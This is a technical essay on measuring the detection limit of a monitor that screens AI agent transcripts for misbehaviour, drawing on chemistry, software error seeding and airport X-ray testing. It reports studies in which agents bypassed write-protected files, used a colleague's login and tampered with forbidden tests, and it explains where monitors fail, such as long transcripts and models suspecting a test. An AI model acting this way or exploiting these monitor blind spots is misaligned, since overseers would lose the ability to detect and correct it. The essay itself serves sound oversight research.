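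A limit below two cells seems to contradict the floor of three. A likely explanation is that the test can track several marker sequences per cancer cell, so DNA from two cells can provide more than three chances of detection. Misbehaviour could also provide several chances if it leaves separate traces in several transcripts. The floor applies to independent chances of detection, so the tester has to work out what counts as one.

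Planting cases at known ratios can also show that a claimed detection limit is too low. *Simple deep sequencing-based post-remission MRD surveillance predicts clinical relapse in B-ALL* reports that a leukaemia test detected about 50 cells per million with 0.5 micrograms of DNA, 10 per million with 2.5 micrograms, and 1 per million with 5 micrograms. But 5 micrograms is the DNA of about 760,000 cells, so at 1 per million, nearly half of such samples would contain no leukaemic cell. The test did find the leukaemia in at least one repeat at that level, but this is a weaker result than finding it 95% of the time. If each leukaemic cell carries one copy of the marker, the 95% limit for 5 micrograms cannot be below about 4 per million.

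Some screens need more than one hit before anyone acts. *Personalized and Tumor Informed Circulating Tumor DNA Assay for Molecular Residual Disease* gives the general formula, a binomial sum for the probability of at least x positives, and sets the detection limit at the lowest frequency where this probability reaches 95%. Requiring two hits raises the expected number of cases that must be caught from 3 to about 4.7, and requiring three raises it to about 6.3. If the company wanted two confirmed cases before it investigated, its limit would rise from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 17,000.

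All these figures apply to the wider traffic from which the transcripts were sampled. If the 100,000 transcripts are all of the traffic, the only element of chance is whether the classifier misses a target. Two targets are then enough, because the classifier would miss both only 4% of the time if its misses are independent.

### Counting flags without reading them

The sampling floor assumes that somebody can tell true flags from false ones. If the company only counts the flagged transcripts and nobody reads them, it faces Currie's problem of detecting a weak radioactive source against a background.

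Let B be the expected number of false alarms, which is N times the false positive rate, or 100 for the company. If false alarms are independent, their number varies from batch to batch with a standard deviation of √B, or 10. With k = 1.645, false alarms exceed B by more than k√B, about 16 flags, only 5% of the time, so an excess of k√B is the critical level.

Now suppose that targets add L flags on average. The total then varies with a standard deviation of √(B + L). For the excess to exceed the critical level 95% of the time, L has to satisfy

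L = k√B + k√(B + L).

Subtracting k√B from both sides and squaring gives

L² − 2kL√B + k²B = k²B + k²L.

The terms k²B cancel. Dividing by L leaves L = k² + 2k√B, or

L = 2.71 + 3.29√B.

With 100 expected false alarms, L is about 36 extra flags. At a recall of 80%, it takes about 45 targets in 100,000 transcripts to produce them, a prevalence of about 1 in 2,200. If reviewers read all the roughly 100 flagged transcripts and make no mistakes, the limit falls by a factor of about twelve, to the sampling floor of 1 in 27,000.

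Reviewing the flagged items removes the background, so B becomes zero. The formula then gives 2.71, slightly below the exact value of 3, because it approximates the Poisson distribution with a normal one.

The advantage of reading over counting grows with the number of transcripts. With 100 times as many transcripts, the floor for reading falls by a factor of 100, while the limit for counting falls by a factor of only about 11. Counting improves more slowly because false alarms increase in proportion to the number of transcripts, and the random variation in the false alarm count increases with the square root of that count.

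### An uncertain false positive rate

The formula above treats the expected number of false alarms as known, but the company estimates it from blanks, which adds uncertainty. Currie's table, which NIST reproduces, covers the case in which the analyst measures the blank once, for as long as the sample. The factor 3.29 then becomes 4.65. If the company compared 100,000 transcripts with 100,000 blanks, the detection limit would rise from 1 in 2,200 to about 1 in 1,600.

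Ludlum's *Detection sensitivity MDA and LLD*, from a maker of radiation detectors, gives a formula for any length of background measurement. With transcripts in place of minutes, and m blanks used to measure the false positive rate f, it becomes

p = (2.71 + 3.29√(Nf(1 + N/m))) / (Nr).

If the company screens more and more transcripts but never adds any blanks, N/m grows and the limit stops falling. It approaches

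p = 3.29√(f/m) / r.

The quantity √(f/m) is the standard error of the measured false positive rate. With 25,000 blanks and a rate of 0.1%, the company would expect 25 false alarms, give or take 5, so the standard error is 0.02 percentage points. The floor is 3.29 × 0.02 / 0.8, or about 0.08%, which is roughly 1 in 1,200. An excess smaller than this could mean only that the false positive rate was slightly higher than the rate measured on the blanks.

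The table compares the limits as the number of transcripts grows.

| Transcripts screened | Flags only counted, false positive rate known exactly | Flags only counted, rate measured on 25,000 blanks | Every flag read without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 1,050 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 7,500 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 270,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 2.7 million |

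To halve the floor, the company would have to measure four times as many blanks. The standard error accounts only for random variation, not for changes in the false positive rate. If users start to make new kinds of request and the false positive rate rises from 0.1% to 0.12%, the company will see 20 extra flags per 100,000 transcripts. That is above the critical level of 16, so the company could easily mistake the change for a rise in misbehaviour.

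Reading even some of the flagged transcripts is usually a better use of effort. Ten million transcripts would produce about 10,000 false alarms, probably too many to read. If reviewers read a random tenth of the flags, the screen's overall recall falls from 80% to 8%, and the sampling floor is about 1 in 270,000. That is still more than 200 times lower than the limit from counting all the flags against 25,000 blanks.

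### Choosing the threshold for the lowest limit

The limit also depends on the classifier's threshold, and the most accurate threshold is generally not the best one. Hagen, Jarman and colleagues (2022), in *Reduction of detection limit and quantification uncertainty due to interferent*, showed this for radiation detectors. They trained a small neural network to distinguish neutrons from photons by the shape of the light pulses that each produces in a crystal. For every possible threshold, they counted the photons that the network would mistake for neutrons and calculated the critical level as

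2.33√(n + 0.4) + 1.35,

where n is that number of mistakes. The factor 2.33 is Currie's value for a single blank measurement. The 0.4 is a correction for small counts, which they take from MARLAP's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2004), part of a US government manual for radiation laboratories. They then worked out the detection limit from the critical level and divided it by the share of neutrons that the network caught, so the result reflects both kinds of error.

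The detection limit was poor at very high thresholds, where the network caught hardly any neutrons, and at very low ones, where too many photons got through. With photons 10,000 times as common as neutrons, the threshold with the highest accuracy gave a detection limit about twice as high as the best threshold did. The labels came from automatic sorting of the pulses because a pure neutron source is almost impossible to make. The researchers believe that more than 99% of the labels are right, but the comparison of thresholds does not depend on that estimate. *Improvement of Nuclide Detection through Graph Spectroscopic Analysis Framework* (2025) has since used the same framework, which applies to any method that scores events individually.

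The best threshold depends on what the company does with the flags. Suppose a stricter threshold would cut the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% and recall from 80% to 50%. If the company only counts flags, the stricter threshold is better, because the expected false alarms fall from 100 to 10 and the detection limit goes from 1 in 2,200 to 1 in 3,800. If reviewers read every flag, the stricter threshold is worse, because the limit goes from 1 in 27,000 to 1 in 17,000. If it only counts flags, the company should roughly minimise √f/r, where f is the false positive rate and r is recall. If reviewers read every flag, it should catch as many targets as it can without producing more flags than they can handle.

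Hagen and colleagues also estimated how common the signal was, using two thresholds and ignoring every event that scored between them. On data from a detector of radioactive argon, with background events 1,000 times as common as the signal, those middle events added more noise than information, and ignoring them cut the uncertainty to a third of what the most accurate single threshold gave. At the lowest signal levels, the single-threshold estimate was so uncertain that it was compatible with no signal at all.

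### Planted errors that leave no trace

All of these formulas divide by recall. If recall is zero, no number of items is enough, and planting cases is a good way to find this out early. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) reports finding zero recall this way with an AI system for financial audits.

The researchers generated 120 bundles of documents for fictional manufacturing companies, each with ten files such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements. Twenty bundles were clean, and the other 100 each contained one planted error. There were five types of error, such as a wrong total or an impossible sequence of dates, and four levels of difficulty, with five bundles for each combination. As in a dilution series, the levels ranged from large discrepancies down to barely noticeable ones. The researchers also ran the system on a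 clean version of each of the 100 bundles with errors, for 220 runs in all.

The audit system found none of the errors. The researchers had also set up eight automatic checks on the system's records, such as how completely it extracted data and how long each stage took. In the 100 pairs, these checks raised the same pattern of alerts with errors as without them, although the researchers had expected the records to vary more when a bundle contained an error. They therefore could not fit a curve or report a detection limit.

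Two constant faults in the audit system caused this. The system read every document as an invoice, and the stage that should have compared documents never received any others to compare. As a result, one check raised about 46 alerts in every run. The planted errors were undetectable because they added nothing to this count. Boston and colleagues say that the faults masked the errors, but the count varied so little between runs (standard deviation 1.0) that even four or five extra alerts in a single run would have stood out. Running thousands more bundles would not have revealed the errors, but repairing the two faults might.

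Before the experiment, a separate program confirmed that every planted error was in the right document and field. Without that check, the researchers could not have ruled out that the planting had failed. *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark of faults in AI agents, is stricter. It requires a planted fault to pass five tests, one of which is that people confirm the fault is real. The clean runs were also useful. Another check raised one critical alert in all 220 runs, and the researchers traced it to hidden files that their simulator had included in the document count.

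Medical laboratories check for a failed instrument by including a positive control, a sample that any working test should detect. Klimova and colleagues used a mixture of lymphoma cells rich in the relevant mutations as the control in every batch. The company could similarly plant a few obvious cases first, and plant subtle ones only after the screen catches the obvious ones.

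## Making planted cases resemble real ones

Recall measured on planted cases applies to real ones only if both are equally easy to find. Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when they began adding errors to programs to estimate how many were already there.

### Error seeding in software

According to QATestLab, a software testing company, Harlan Mills of IBM proposed the method, called *error seeding*, in 1972. Suppose a tester seeds 20 errors in a program, and the tests find 15 of them, along with 30 native errors, which the programmers had made. Since the tests found 75% of the seeded errors, the tester assumes that they found 75% of the native ones too. This gives an estimate of 30 / 0.75 = 40 native errors, of which 10 are still undetected.

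Now suppose native errors are only half as likely to be caught. The tests then caught 37.5% of them, so there are 30 / 0.375 = 80 native errors, with 50 still undetected. The tester sees the same counts, 15 and 30, in both situations and can't tell from them which estimate is right.

*Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, uses a fishing analogy to explain the assumption that seeded errors are as easy to find as native ones. A wildlife service tags 1,000 chub and releases them into a lake. If fishermen later catch 50 tagged and 300 untagged chub, the lake holds about 6,000 untagged chub. The service can't use the tagged chub to estimate the number of trout unless trout are equally easy to catch. In the analogy, the chub are seeded errors and the trout are native errors. A tester can't tag unknown native errors, because tagging one would require finding it first. The chapter advises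 against putting much confidence in the estimate, but still recommends an estimate with known weaknesses over a guess.

*An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* tested the assumption that seeded and native errors are roughly equally hard to find. It used 17 Pascal programs that different programmers had written for the same task. The experimenters made 408 versions, each with one seeded error, and measured how long a version ran on average before it failed. Some seeded errors and some native ones were extremely hard to find, which the paper takes as support for the assumption. The estimate needs stronger support, because two groups of errors can both include very hard ones and still differ greatly in average difficulty. Errors of the same type also varied in difficulty, and a seeded error occasionally corrected a native one.

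Varying difficulty does not bias the estimate if seeded and native errors vary in the same way, but the errors that remain will tend to be the harder ones. If the tests find all of 20 easy native errors and half of 20 hard ones, they have found 30 out of 40, or three-quarters. The remaining 10 are all hard, so another equally good round of testing would find about half of them, not three-quarters.

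### What a wrong recall does to the detection limit

The company with 100,000 transcripts estimates the number of targets by dividing the number of confirmed targets by recall, r, and its sampling floor, 3/(Nr), also has recall in the denominator. Halving the real recall therefore doubles both figures. The table assumes that the classifier catches 80% of planted cases and that reviewers confirm eight real targets.

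| Real cases, compared with planted ones | Real recall | Estimated targets in 100,000 transcripts | Sampling floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easy to find | 80% | 10 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Three-quarters as easy | 60% | 13 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Half as easy | 40% | 20 | 1 in 13,000 |
| A tenth as easy | 8% | 100 | 1 in 2,700 |

Planting more cases narrows the confidence interval for recall on planted cases, but it does not correct for differences between planted and real cases. Recall on planted cases is also likely to overstate recall on real ones, because the people who plant cases probably have much the same idea of what misbehaviour looks like as the monitor's developers had.

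### Background effects and commutability in the laboratory

In chemistry, the background material can alter the signal, so the same amount of a substance gives one reading in water and another in blood serum. Chemists call this a *matrix effect*. A substance added by the laboratory may also behave differently from the same substance in a patient's blood. A prepared sample is *commutable* if tests respond to it as they do to patients' samples. The formal check is to measure both kinds of sample with two methods and see whether the two methods' readings are related in the same way for prepared samples as for patients' samples.

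Pineda-Cevallos, Castañón Apilánez and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a candidate reference method for the simultaneous quantification of betaine*, tested the assumption behind commutability studies, though they did not run a formal one. To measure betaine, choline and trimethylamine N-oxide (TMAO) in the serum of stroke patients, they added to each sample a known amount of each substance made with heavier atoms, which a mass spectrometer can tell apart from the natural form. The ratio of natural to heavy molecules then gives the natural amount. If other material in the serum weakens the signal, it should weaken both forms equally and leave the ratio unchanged.

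This works only if the natural and heavy forms of a substance go through the apparatus together. The heavy forms of betaine and TMAO came through at a slightly different time from the natural ones. The first stage of the apparatus separates the serum and passes a small portion to the second. When that portion was only 40 microlitres, it held too little of the heavy form, and the calculated concentrations reached 16 micrograms per gram for betaine and 4 for TMAO. The highest serum concentrations that other researchers had reported were about 5.2 and 0.8. The final method uses a portion twice as large.

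A second fault depended on how much of the heavy form the researchers added. TMAO molecules join up in pairs inside the instrument, and these pairs give the strongest signal. Measuring the pairs gave about 20% of the true natural amount when heavy molecules made up 70% of the TMAO, and 700% when they made up 10%. The result would have been accurate only with equal amounts of the two forms, so a laboratory that tested only equal amounts would have missed the fault. Measuring single molecules gave close to 100% every time.

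The added and natural molecules differed only in the weight of a few atoms, yet this was enough to cause errors of several hundred per cent. The researchers could recognise the first fault because they knew what concentrations were plausible, and they exposed the second by varying the proportions. The company doesn't know how much misbehaviour is plausible, so it depends more on varying the task, the session length, the AI system and the way the case was made.

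### Ways of making planted transcripts

The cheapest way to make realistic planted cases is to have a language model write the whole transcript. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, did this to develop monitors for *scheming*, in which an AI system deceives people about its actions while it pursues goals of its own. One model wrote a complete session, including the tool outputs. A second model rated how likely the session was to come from a real computer, and the pipeline used these ratings to improve the transcript. This method produces a wide variety of cases, but no program runs, so every file listing and error message is a model's imitation of a real one. The transcripts were also short, with a median of about 4,500 tokens (words or parts of words).

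Storf and colleagues made a second set of transcripts with two models. One acted as the agent, with instructions to pursue a harmful goal. The other simulated the computer's response to each command, so the tool outputs were still invented. These transcripts had a median length of about 21,800 tokens, and the misbehaviour more often extended over several steps.

A third set contains 7,500 transcripts of agents working in sandboxes, which are real but isolated computing environments. In half of them, the agent had a harmful side task as well as its ordinary one. The researchers removed the side task's instructions from the transcript and ran a program to check whether the agent had completed the side task. Everything in these transcripts really happened, but the agent misbehaved because somebody told it to. An agent that misbehaved for its own reasons might do so at other moments and in other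 ways. The researchers also excluded about 49% of the runs with a side task because the agent had not completed it. This makes the labels reliable, but the measured recall covers only successful misbehaviour, and a company would probably want to know about failed attempts too.

A tester can keep nearly all of a planted case genuine by editing a real transcript, for example by adding one harmful command to a session in which nothing went wrong. But the rest of the session continues as if the command had never run, and a monitor can learn to detect this mismatch instead of the harm. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on real transcripts with an added command. The model became much better at finding other added commands, but showed no statistically significant improvement on transcripts in which an AI system had disabled a firewall.

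A more recent method starts from a real session and lets an AI system continue it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 coding sessions from a public collection and cut each one at a natural break. A second model, the auditor, played both the user and the computer for up to three more exchanges. It steered the session towards a situation where misbehaviour was possible, such as a task that required changing a write-protected file. Running each session with three AI systems and three situations produced 900 audits. Nobody told the systems to misbehave.

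For the same reason, the tester can't decide how many cases to plant. Depending on the system, the agents got around the write protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions, but used a colleague's login in only 1 to 6. In some sessions the agent never came across the login, so it couldn't misuse it. A continuation becomes a planted case only after somebody has confirmed the misbehaviour. Most of what the method produced was also mild, with about seven in ten audits receiving the lowest score on a ten-point scale of overreach. Claude had written all the original sessions and none of the three systems was a Claude model, so each was continuing another model's work and may have detected this.

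Whatever the method, testers usually filter out failed attempts, and the filter can inflate recall. Suppose the company makes 100 cases, of which its classifier would catch 60. If it filters them with a similar classifier, the filter will also miss many of the other 40. Say it discards 25 of these as failed attempts. The classifier then catches 60 of the remaining 75, and the company reports a recall of 80% when the true figure is 60%. To avoid this, Storf and colleagues gave the filter the instructions the agent had received, so it only had to confirm that the agent had followed them.

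Unrealistic cases can still be good enough for choosing between monitors. Storf and colleagues selected monitors on the two invented sets and tested them on the sandbox transcripts. They measured the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%, scaled so that a perfect monitor scores 1 and a random one 0.1. The selected monitors scored 0.85 and 0.87. A monitor selected and refined on 1,000 other sandbox transcripts scored 0.81, so using invented cases instead did not lower the score. Further tuning on the invented cases mostly didn't raise the score and sometimes lowered it, apparently because the monitors began to fit quirks of the generated text.

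Ranking monitors correctly is not enough to establish a detection limit. The best of three monitors may catch 90% of invented cases but only 50% of real ones, and still rank first on both. The measure also covers false positive rates up to 200 times the company's 0.1%.

### Asking a judge to tell planted from real

A direct way to test realism is to show a judge one planted and one real transcript and ask which is which. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used a language model as the judge. Their *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the planted transcript for the real one. If the two kinds are indistinguishable, the rate should be about 50%.

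In one set of audits, the auditor played both user and computer from the start. The AI system had to repair a program so that it passed a set of tests, one of which was impossible to pass, and the user asked it not to change the tests. This scenario had five versions with ten audits each, and the judge compared every audit with 25 real coding sessions. The win rate was 4.6% when the auditor had to invent everything and 32.8% when it could draw on real instructions, tool definitions and program code.

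The judge's written reasoning is useful for finding what needs repair. When the judge correctly identified an audit, it often cited the transcript being "too clean", but it did so much less often once the auditor had real material to work with. Inconsistent tool results became slightly more common, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

Real material helped little when the story was implausible. In another scenario, the AI system learned that it was about to be shut down and had a chance to prevent it. The win rate was close to zero even with real material. Rewriting the scenario raised the win rate to 15.0% without real material, and adding real material raised it only to 19.3%.

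Planted transcripts may have a low win rate simply because they contain misbehaviour, as real cases would, and not because they are badly made. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real transcripts with one another, it tended to pick the ones with harmful requests as the tests.

Lim and Neo allowed for this in two ways. Ten of their 30 comparison sessions contained real misbehaviour, so the judge could not identify an audit by misbehaviour alone. They also had the judge score the original sessions as a baseline. The original sessions had a win rate of 0.43, and 90 continuations of ten of them had a rate of 0.42 (95% confidence interval for the difference, −0.040 to +0.015). Audits that the auditor built from scratch had a rate of only 0.29, so the judge could detect artificial transcripts at least some of the time. Cutting the transcripts to equal length made little difference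 (0.44 for continuations, 0.45 for originals).

These results come from ten sessions, and the judge saw the real beginning of each session along with the artificial end. Lim and Neo found that 92% of the variation in the audits' win rates was between sessions, so the score reflects the quality of the real beginning more than that of the artificial end. A stricter test would have the judge identify where the real session stops. The same model also served as auditor and judge, and it may have failed to detect its own habits. The company should choose a judge at least as capable as its monitor, because otherwise the monitor could be relying on clues that the judge didn't detect.

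### Looking for artefacts with simpler tests

A simple word-count classifier can sometimes reveal more than a judge. The tester labels each transcript as target or non-target, counts how often each word appears in it, and trains the classifier on those counts alone. The classifier cannot understand what happened in a session, so if it separates the two groups well on transcripts held back from training, the groups differ in vocabulary. A more sophisticated detector may be relying on the same difference.

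In a 2026 experiment, a researcher trained a probe, a small classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to recognise when the model was working out whether to take a rare action. The probe had an area under the ROC curve of 0.94, but only 0.83 on tasks that involved email. A word-count classifier that saw only the prompts reached 0.90, well above the 0.75 at which the researcher had planned to reject the dataset. Most of the probe's apparent success could therefore have come from the wording of the tasks, though the comparison doesn't prove this. Without the comparison, 0.94 would have looked like strong evidence that the probe worked.

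Some difference in vocabulary between planted and ordinary transcripts is legitimate, because misbehaviour involves commands that ordinary sessions seldom contain. To test whether the classifier is also detecting artefacts of how the planted transcripts were made, a tester can make harmless transcripts in the same way and compare how often the classifier flags them with how often it flags real harmless ones. If it flags 5% of the artificial transcripts and 0.1% of the real ones, it is reacting to how they were made, and the measured recall is too high.

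Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, used harmless transcripts in this way to test the audit environment they had built at the UK government's AI Security Institute. They took real coding sessions by the institute's staff, had a model summarise the task in each, and ran the same tasks again in the artificial environment, so that only the surroundings differed. When AI models had to pick the artificial session out of a pair, the best was right 62% of the time and most did worse than chance. But when the artificial sessions contained an opportunity for sabotage, every model identified them more often. The environment was therefore close to realistic, and the models recognised the sabotage audits mainly by the task.

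### Recall by difficulty and by length

Even realistic planted cases can come in the wrong proportions. Suppose that half of the company's 100 planted cases are blatant and half are subtle, and that its classifier catches all 50 blatant ones and 30 of the subtle ones. Overall recall is 80%. If nine out of ten real cases are subtle, real recall is

0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 60% = 64%,

and the sampling floor is about 1 in 21,000 instead of 1 in 27,000. A reader who knows only the overall figure can't make this correction. A report should therefore give recall for each level of difficulty, and a cautious company would use the lowest figure, 60%, for a floor of 1 in 20,000. Each group needs enough cases of its own: with 30 caught out of 50, the 95% confidence interval still runs from about 46% to 72%.

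The tester has to define the levels of subtlety before running the classifier. If "subtle" means the classifier missed the case, recall on subtle cases is zero by definition. Better measures of subtlety are the number of sabotaged lines or the time an experienced reader needs to find the problem.

Length matters as well, and test transcripts are often too short. AI coding sessions can exceed 500,000 tokens, but benchmarks for monitors seldom include transcripts longer than 100,000. When researchers put 800,000 tokens of harmless activity before transcripts that contained a dangerous action, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the action 2 to 30 times as often as they did without it. This is equivalent to a matrix effect, since only the background had changed.

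If the company measured its 80% recall on short transcripts, the smallest increase in these results, a doubling of the miss rate, would lower recall to 60% on long ones. A larger increase could lower it to almost zero. The company should plant cases in transcripts whose lengths match those of its real traffic and report recall for each range of lengths. It also needs to measure the false positive rate separately for long transcripts. The researchers kept their false positive rate below 2% but did not measure it precisely, so their results are more reliable for comparing lengths than for comparing models.

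### When the AI system suspects a test

All these checks concern the detector. A finished transcript only has to look real to the classifier and to the people who read its flags. If it contains artefacts that the classifier can pick up, recall will look too high. When an evaluator runs an AI system to see whether it will misbehave, the situation also has to look real to the system. If the system takes the situation for a test, it may behave better, which would make misbehaviour look too rare.

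The usual measure of suspicion is how often a system mentions, without being asked, that it may be in a test. In the sabotage audits by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it. For an early version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. The rates were far lower in the 900 continuation audits. A scan for such remarks marked the system as unsure whether the situation was real in five of them, and the system never asserted that it was in a test. The same scan flagged one of the 100 real sessions, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%, so this comparison mainly shows that both rates are low.

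Some suspicion of being tested is realistic. Two Claude models that received real but harmful user requests mentioned a possible test in about 1% of their answers. Souly and colleagues argue that an evaluation still represents ordinary use if its task arouses suspicion but would arouse just as much there. An evaluator should therefore try to match the level of suspicion in real sessions rather than eliminate it.

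Excess suspicion reduces the number of runs that could reveal a failure. Suppose a system suspects a test in 36% of 3,000 runs and never misbehaves when it does. That leaves about 1,900 useful runs, so the smallest failure probability that the evaluation can detect rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 640. This is the favourable case, in which suspicion is unrelated to the opportunity to misbehave. If the system becomes suspicious whenever it has a tempting opportunity, no number of runs will be enough. A system can also suspect a test without mentioning it, so the rate at which it mentions suspicion is only a lower limit on how often it is suspicious.

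So far, there is little evidence that suspicion changes behaviour in these audits. When Kissane and colleagues raised the realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 tampered with the forbidden tests did not change significantly. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 tampered slightly more often in the realistic audits, but the margins of error were wide. However, most audits are still recognisable at a win rate of 32.8%, and the researchers point out that a system might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, or almost certain that it is a test.

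### Kinds of failure that nobody planted

Tests of realism can only examine the cases that somebody made. They can't measure recall on a kind of misbehaviour that nobody thought of. If a share u of real cases belongs to such kinds, and recall on the rest is 80%, overall recall lies somewhere between

0.8(1 − u) and 0.8(1 − u) + u.

The range is 72% to 82% when u is 10%, and 40% to 90% when u is 50%. Planting more cases of the familiar kinds neither narrows the range nor helps estimate u.

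Software testers partly justify planting simple errors by assuming that tests that catch simple errors will also catch complex ones, because a complex error amounts to several simple ones combined. *Fault-Based Testing* calls this assumption the coupling effect. There is less reason to expect it to hold for a monitor, because misbehaviour that consists of many steps may contain no single step that looks wrong.

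The chapter recommends basing seeded errors on records of real errors instead of guesses. A company could likewise model its planted cases on incidents that it or other companies have had. To find out whether its screen would have caught real cases, it will still need some that came to light in another way, such as through a customer's complaint.

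## Testing a screen in operation, including its human reviewers

The classifier is only the first stage of the company's screen. Later filters discard some of its flags to save the reviewers' time, and the reviewers read the rest and decide which to escalate for investigation. Each stage can lose real targets, so the screen's recall is lower than the classifier's. To measure the screen's recall, the company has to test the whole procedure, including the reviewers, while it is running.

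### Multiplying the recall of each stage

The running example has so far assumed that the company loses no targets after the classifier. Suppose instead that the later filters keep 70% of the targets that the classifier flags, and that reviewers escalate 60% of the targets they receive. The screen's recall is then

0.80 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.336,

or about 34%. The sampling floor, the lowest prevalence that the screen can reliably reveal, rises with each loss.

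| After this stage | Share of targets the stage passes on | Targets left out of 10 | Sampling floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 80% | 8.0 | 1 in 27,000 |
| Later filters | 70% | 5.6 | 1 in 19,000 |
| Reviewers | 60% | 3.4 | 1 in 11,000 |

A company that ignores the later stages will also underestimate how much misbehaviour there is. Its reviewers will escalate three or four targets on average. If the company divides that number by the classifier's recall alone, it will estimate that the 100,000 transcripts contain about four targets, when they contain 10.

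The classifier may not be the best stage to improve. A perfect classifier would raise the screen's recall only to 42%, which gives a floor of 1 in 14,000. Getting reviewers to escalate 90% of the targets they receive, instead of 60%, would raise recall to 50%, which gives a floor of 1 in 17,000.

The multiplication is exact only if each rate describes the targets that reach that stage. If the company tests each stage on a separate set of planted cases, it assumes that a target's chance of passing one stage is unrelated to its chance of passing the others, which is often false. In the earlier example, without the later filters, the classifier catches every blatant target and 60% of an equal number of subtle ones, or 80% overall. The reviewers, tested separately, escalate 90% of blatant cases and 30% of subtle ones, or 60% overall. Multiplying 80% by 60% gives 48%, but the true figure is 54%,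 because the classifier has already lost many of the subtle cases that the reviewers would have missed anyway. If the reviewers instead escalated 30% of blatant cases and 90% of subtle ones, the true figure would be 42%, because they would miss most of the blatant cases that the classifier catches.

With three stages the uncertainty is much larger. If the company measured the 80%, 70% and 60% separately, the screen's recall could be anywhere from 10%, if every stage loses different targets, to 60%, if the earlier stages lose only targets that the reviewers would have missed. The company can avoid this problem by planting cases before the first filter and counting how many the reviewers escalate. If they escalate 34 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the screen's recall is about 25% to 44%. Recording where each of the other 66 dropped out is still useful, because the company can then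 see which stage to repair.

The same assumption comes up when a company adds a second reviewer. If two reviewers each escalate 60% of targets and their misses are independent, at least one of them will escalate 84%. But some targets are hard for everybody. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* describes an experiment in which people searched the same displays twice. In one type of display, they missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected if the misses were independent. If two reviewers' shared misses exceeded the independent rate by the same ratio, at least one of them would escalate about 70% of targets instead of 84%.

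### False images in airport X-ray screening

Airports use *threat image projection* to test human reviewers during ordinary work. As a security officer screens passengers' bags, the X-ray machine occasionally adds a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, studied a European airport where 2.9% of cabin bags received a false image. An officer who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether the item was a false image. If so, the officer inspects the picture again without it; otherwise, staff search the bag by hand or test it for traces of explosives. A message also appears when an officer fails to respond to a false image in time, according to *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*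 (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005).

The system records a hit or a miss for every false image, so an officer's score measures recall but not false alarms. The airport's system did count how many other bags officers rejected, but many of those broke the rules on liquids or electronics, so officers were right to reject them.

Buser and colleagues analysed 1.2 million responses from 728 officers over four years. They first examined how many false images an officer has to see before the score is reliable. In the first six months, 93 images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between officers and 30% from chance. That is reliable enough for comparing groups. For decisions about individuals, such as ordering extra training, they recommend at least 0.8, which took 159 images.

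By the last six months, the numbers had doubled to 189 and 324. Average scores had risen to about 90%, so officers differed less from one another and chance accounted for more of the remaining variation. The officers may have become better at finding threats, or they may have learned to recognise the images, and the data could not separate the two. Each type of machine used a library of about 1,000 images, and the airport replaced at least a tenth of them every year. A company that reuses planted transcripts has the same problem and should retire those its reviewers have already seen.

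Buser and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how well officers detect real items by comparing them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which recruits tried to carry prohibited items through security in their bags. Officers found the item in 79% of tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on false images had about 1.5 times the odds of finding it. But officers scored higher on false images than on covert tests, so an officer who detects 90% of false images will probably detect fewer than 90% of real threats. One likely reason is poor realism. In earlier research at an international airport, officers considered about a third of the false images unrealistic.

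The 79% also depends on the mix of tests, because the odds of finding an item were about eight times lower in the most complex tests than in the simplest. The evidence comes from a single airport, and an earlier study by other researchers found a correlation between the two measures in one set of data but not in another. False images seem useful for comparing officers and tracking their performance over time, but less useful for estimating what share of real threats they would catch.

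Putting a planted transcript straight into the reviewers' queue is like projecting a false image onto an airport X-ray display. It tests only one stage, but the company can do it often and with little effort. Planting a transcript before the first filter is more like a covert test at an airport, which can also cover manual searches and pat-downs. The company needs this second test too, because only it measures the recall of the whole screen.

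### People miss more targets when targets are rare

Threat image projection also helps keep officers alert. Real bombs are extremely rare in baggage, and people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that somewhat resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

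In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) repeated the experiment with 20 new volunteers and simpler pictures. They let half of the volunteers press a key to correct their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Tools missed without corrections | Tools missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

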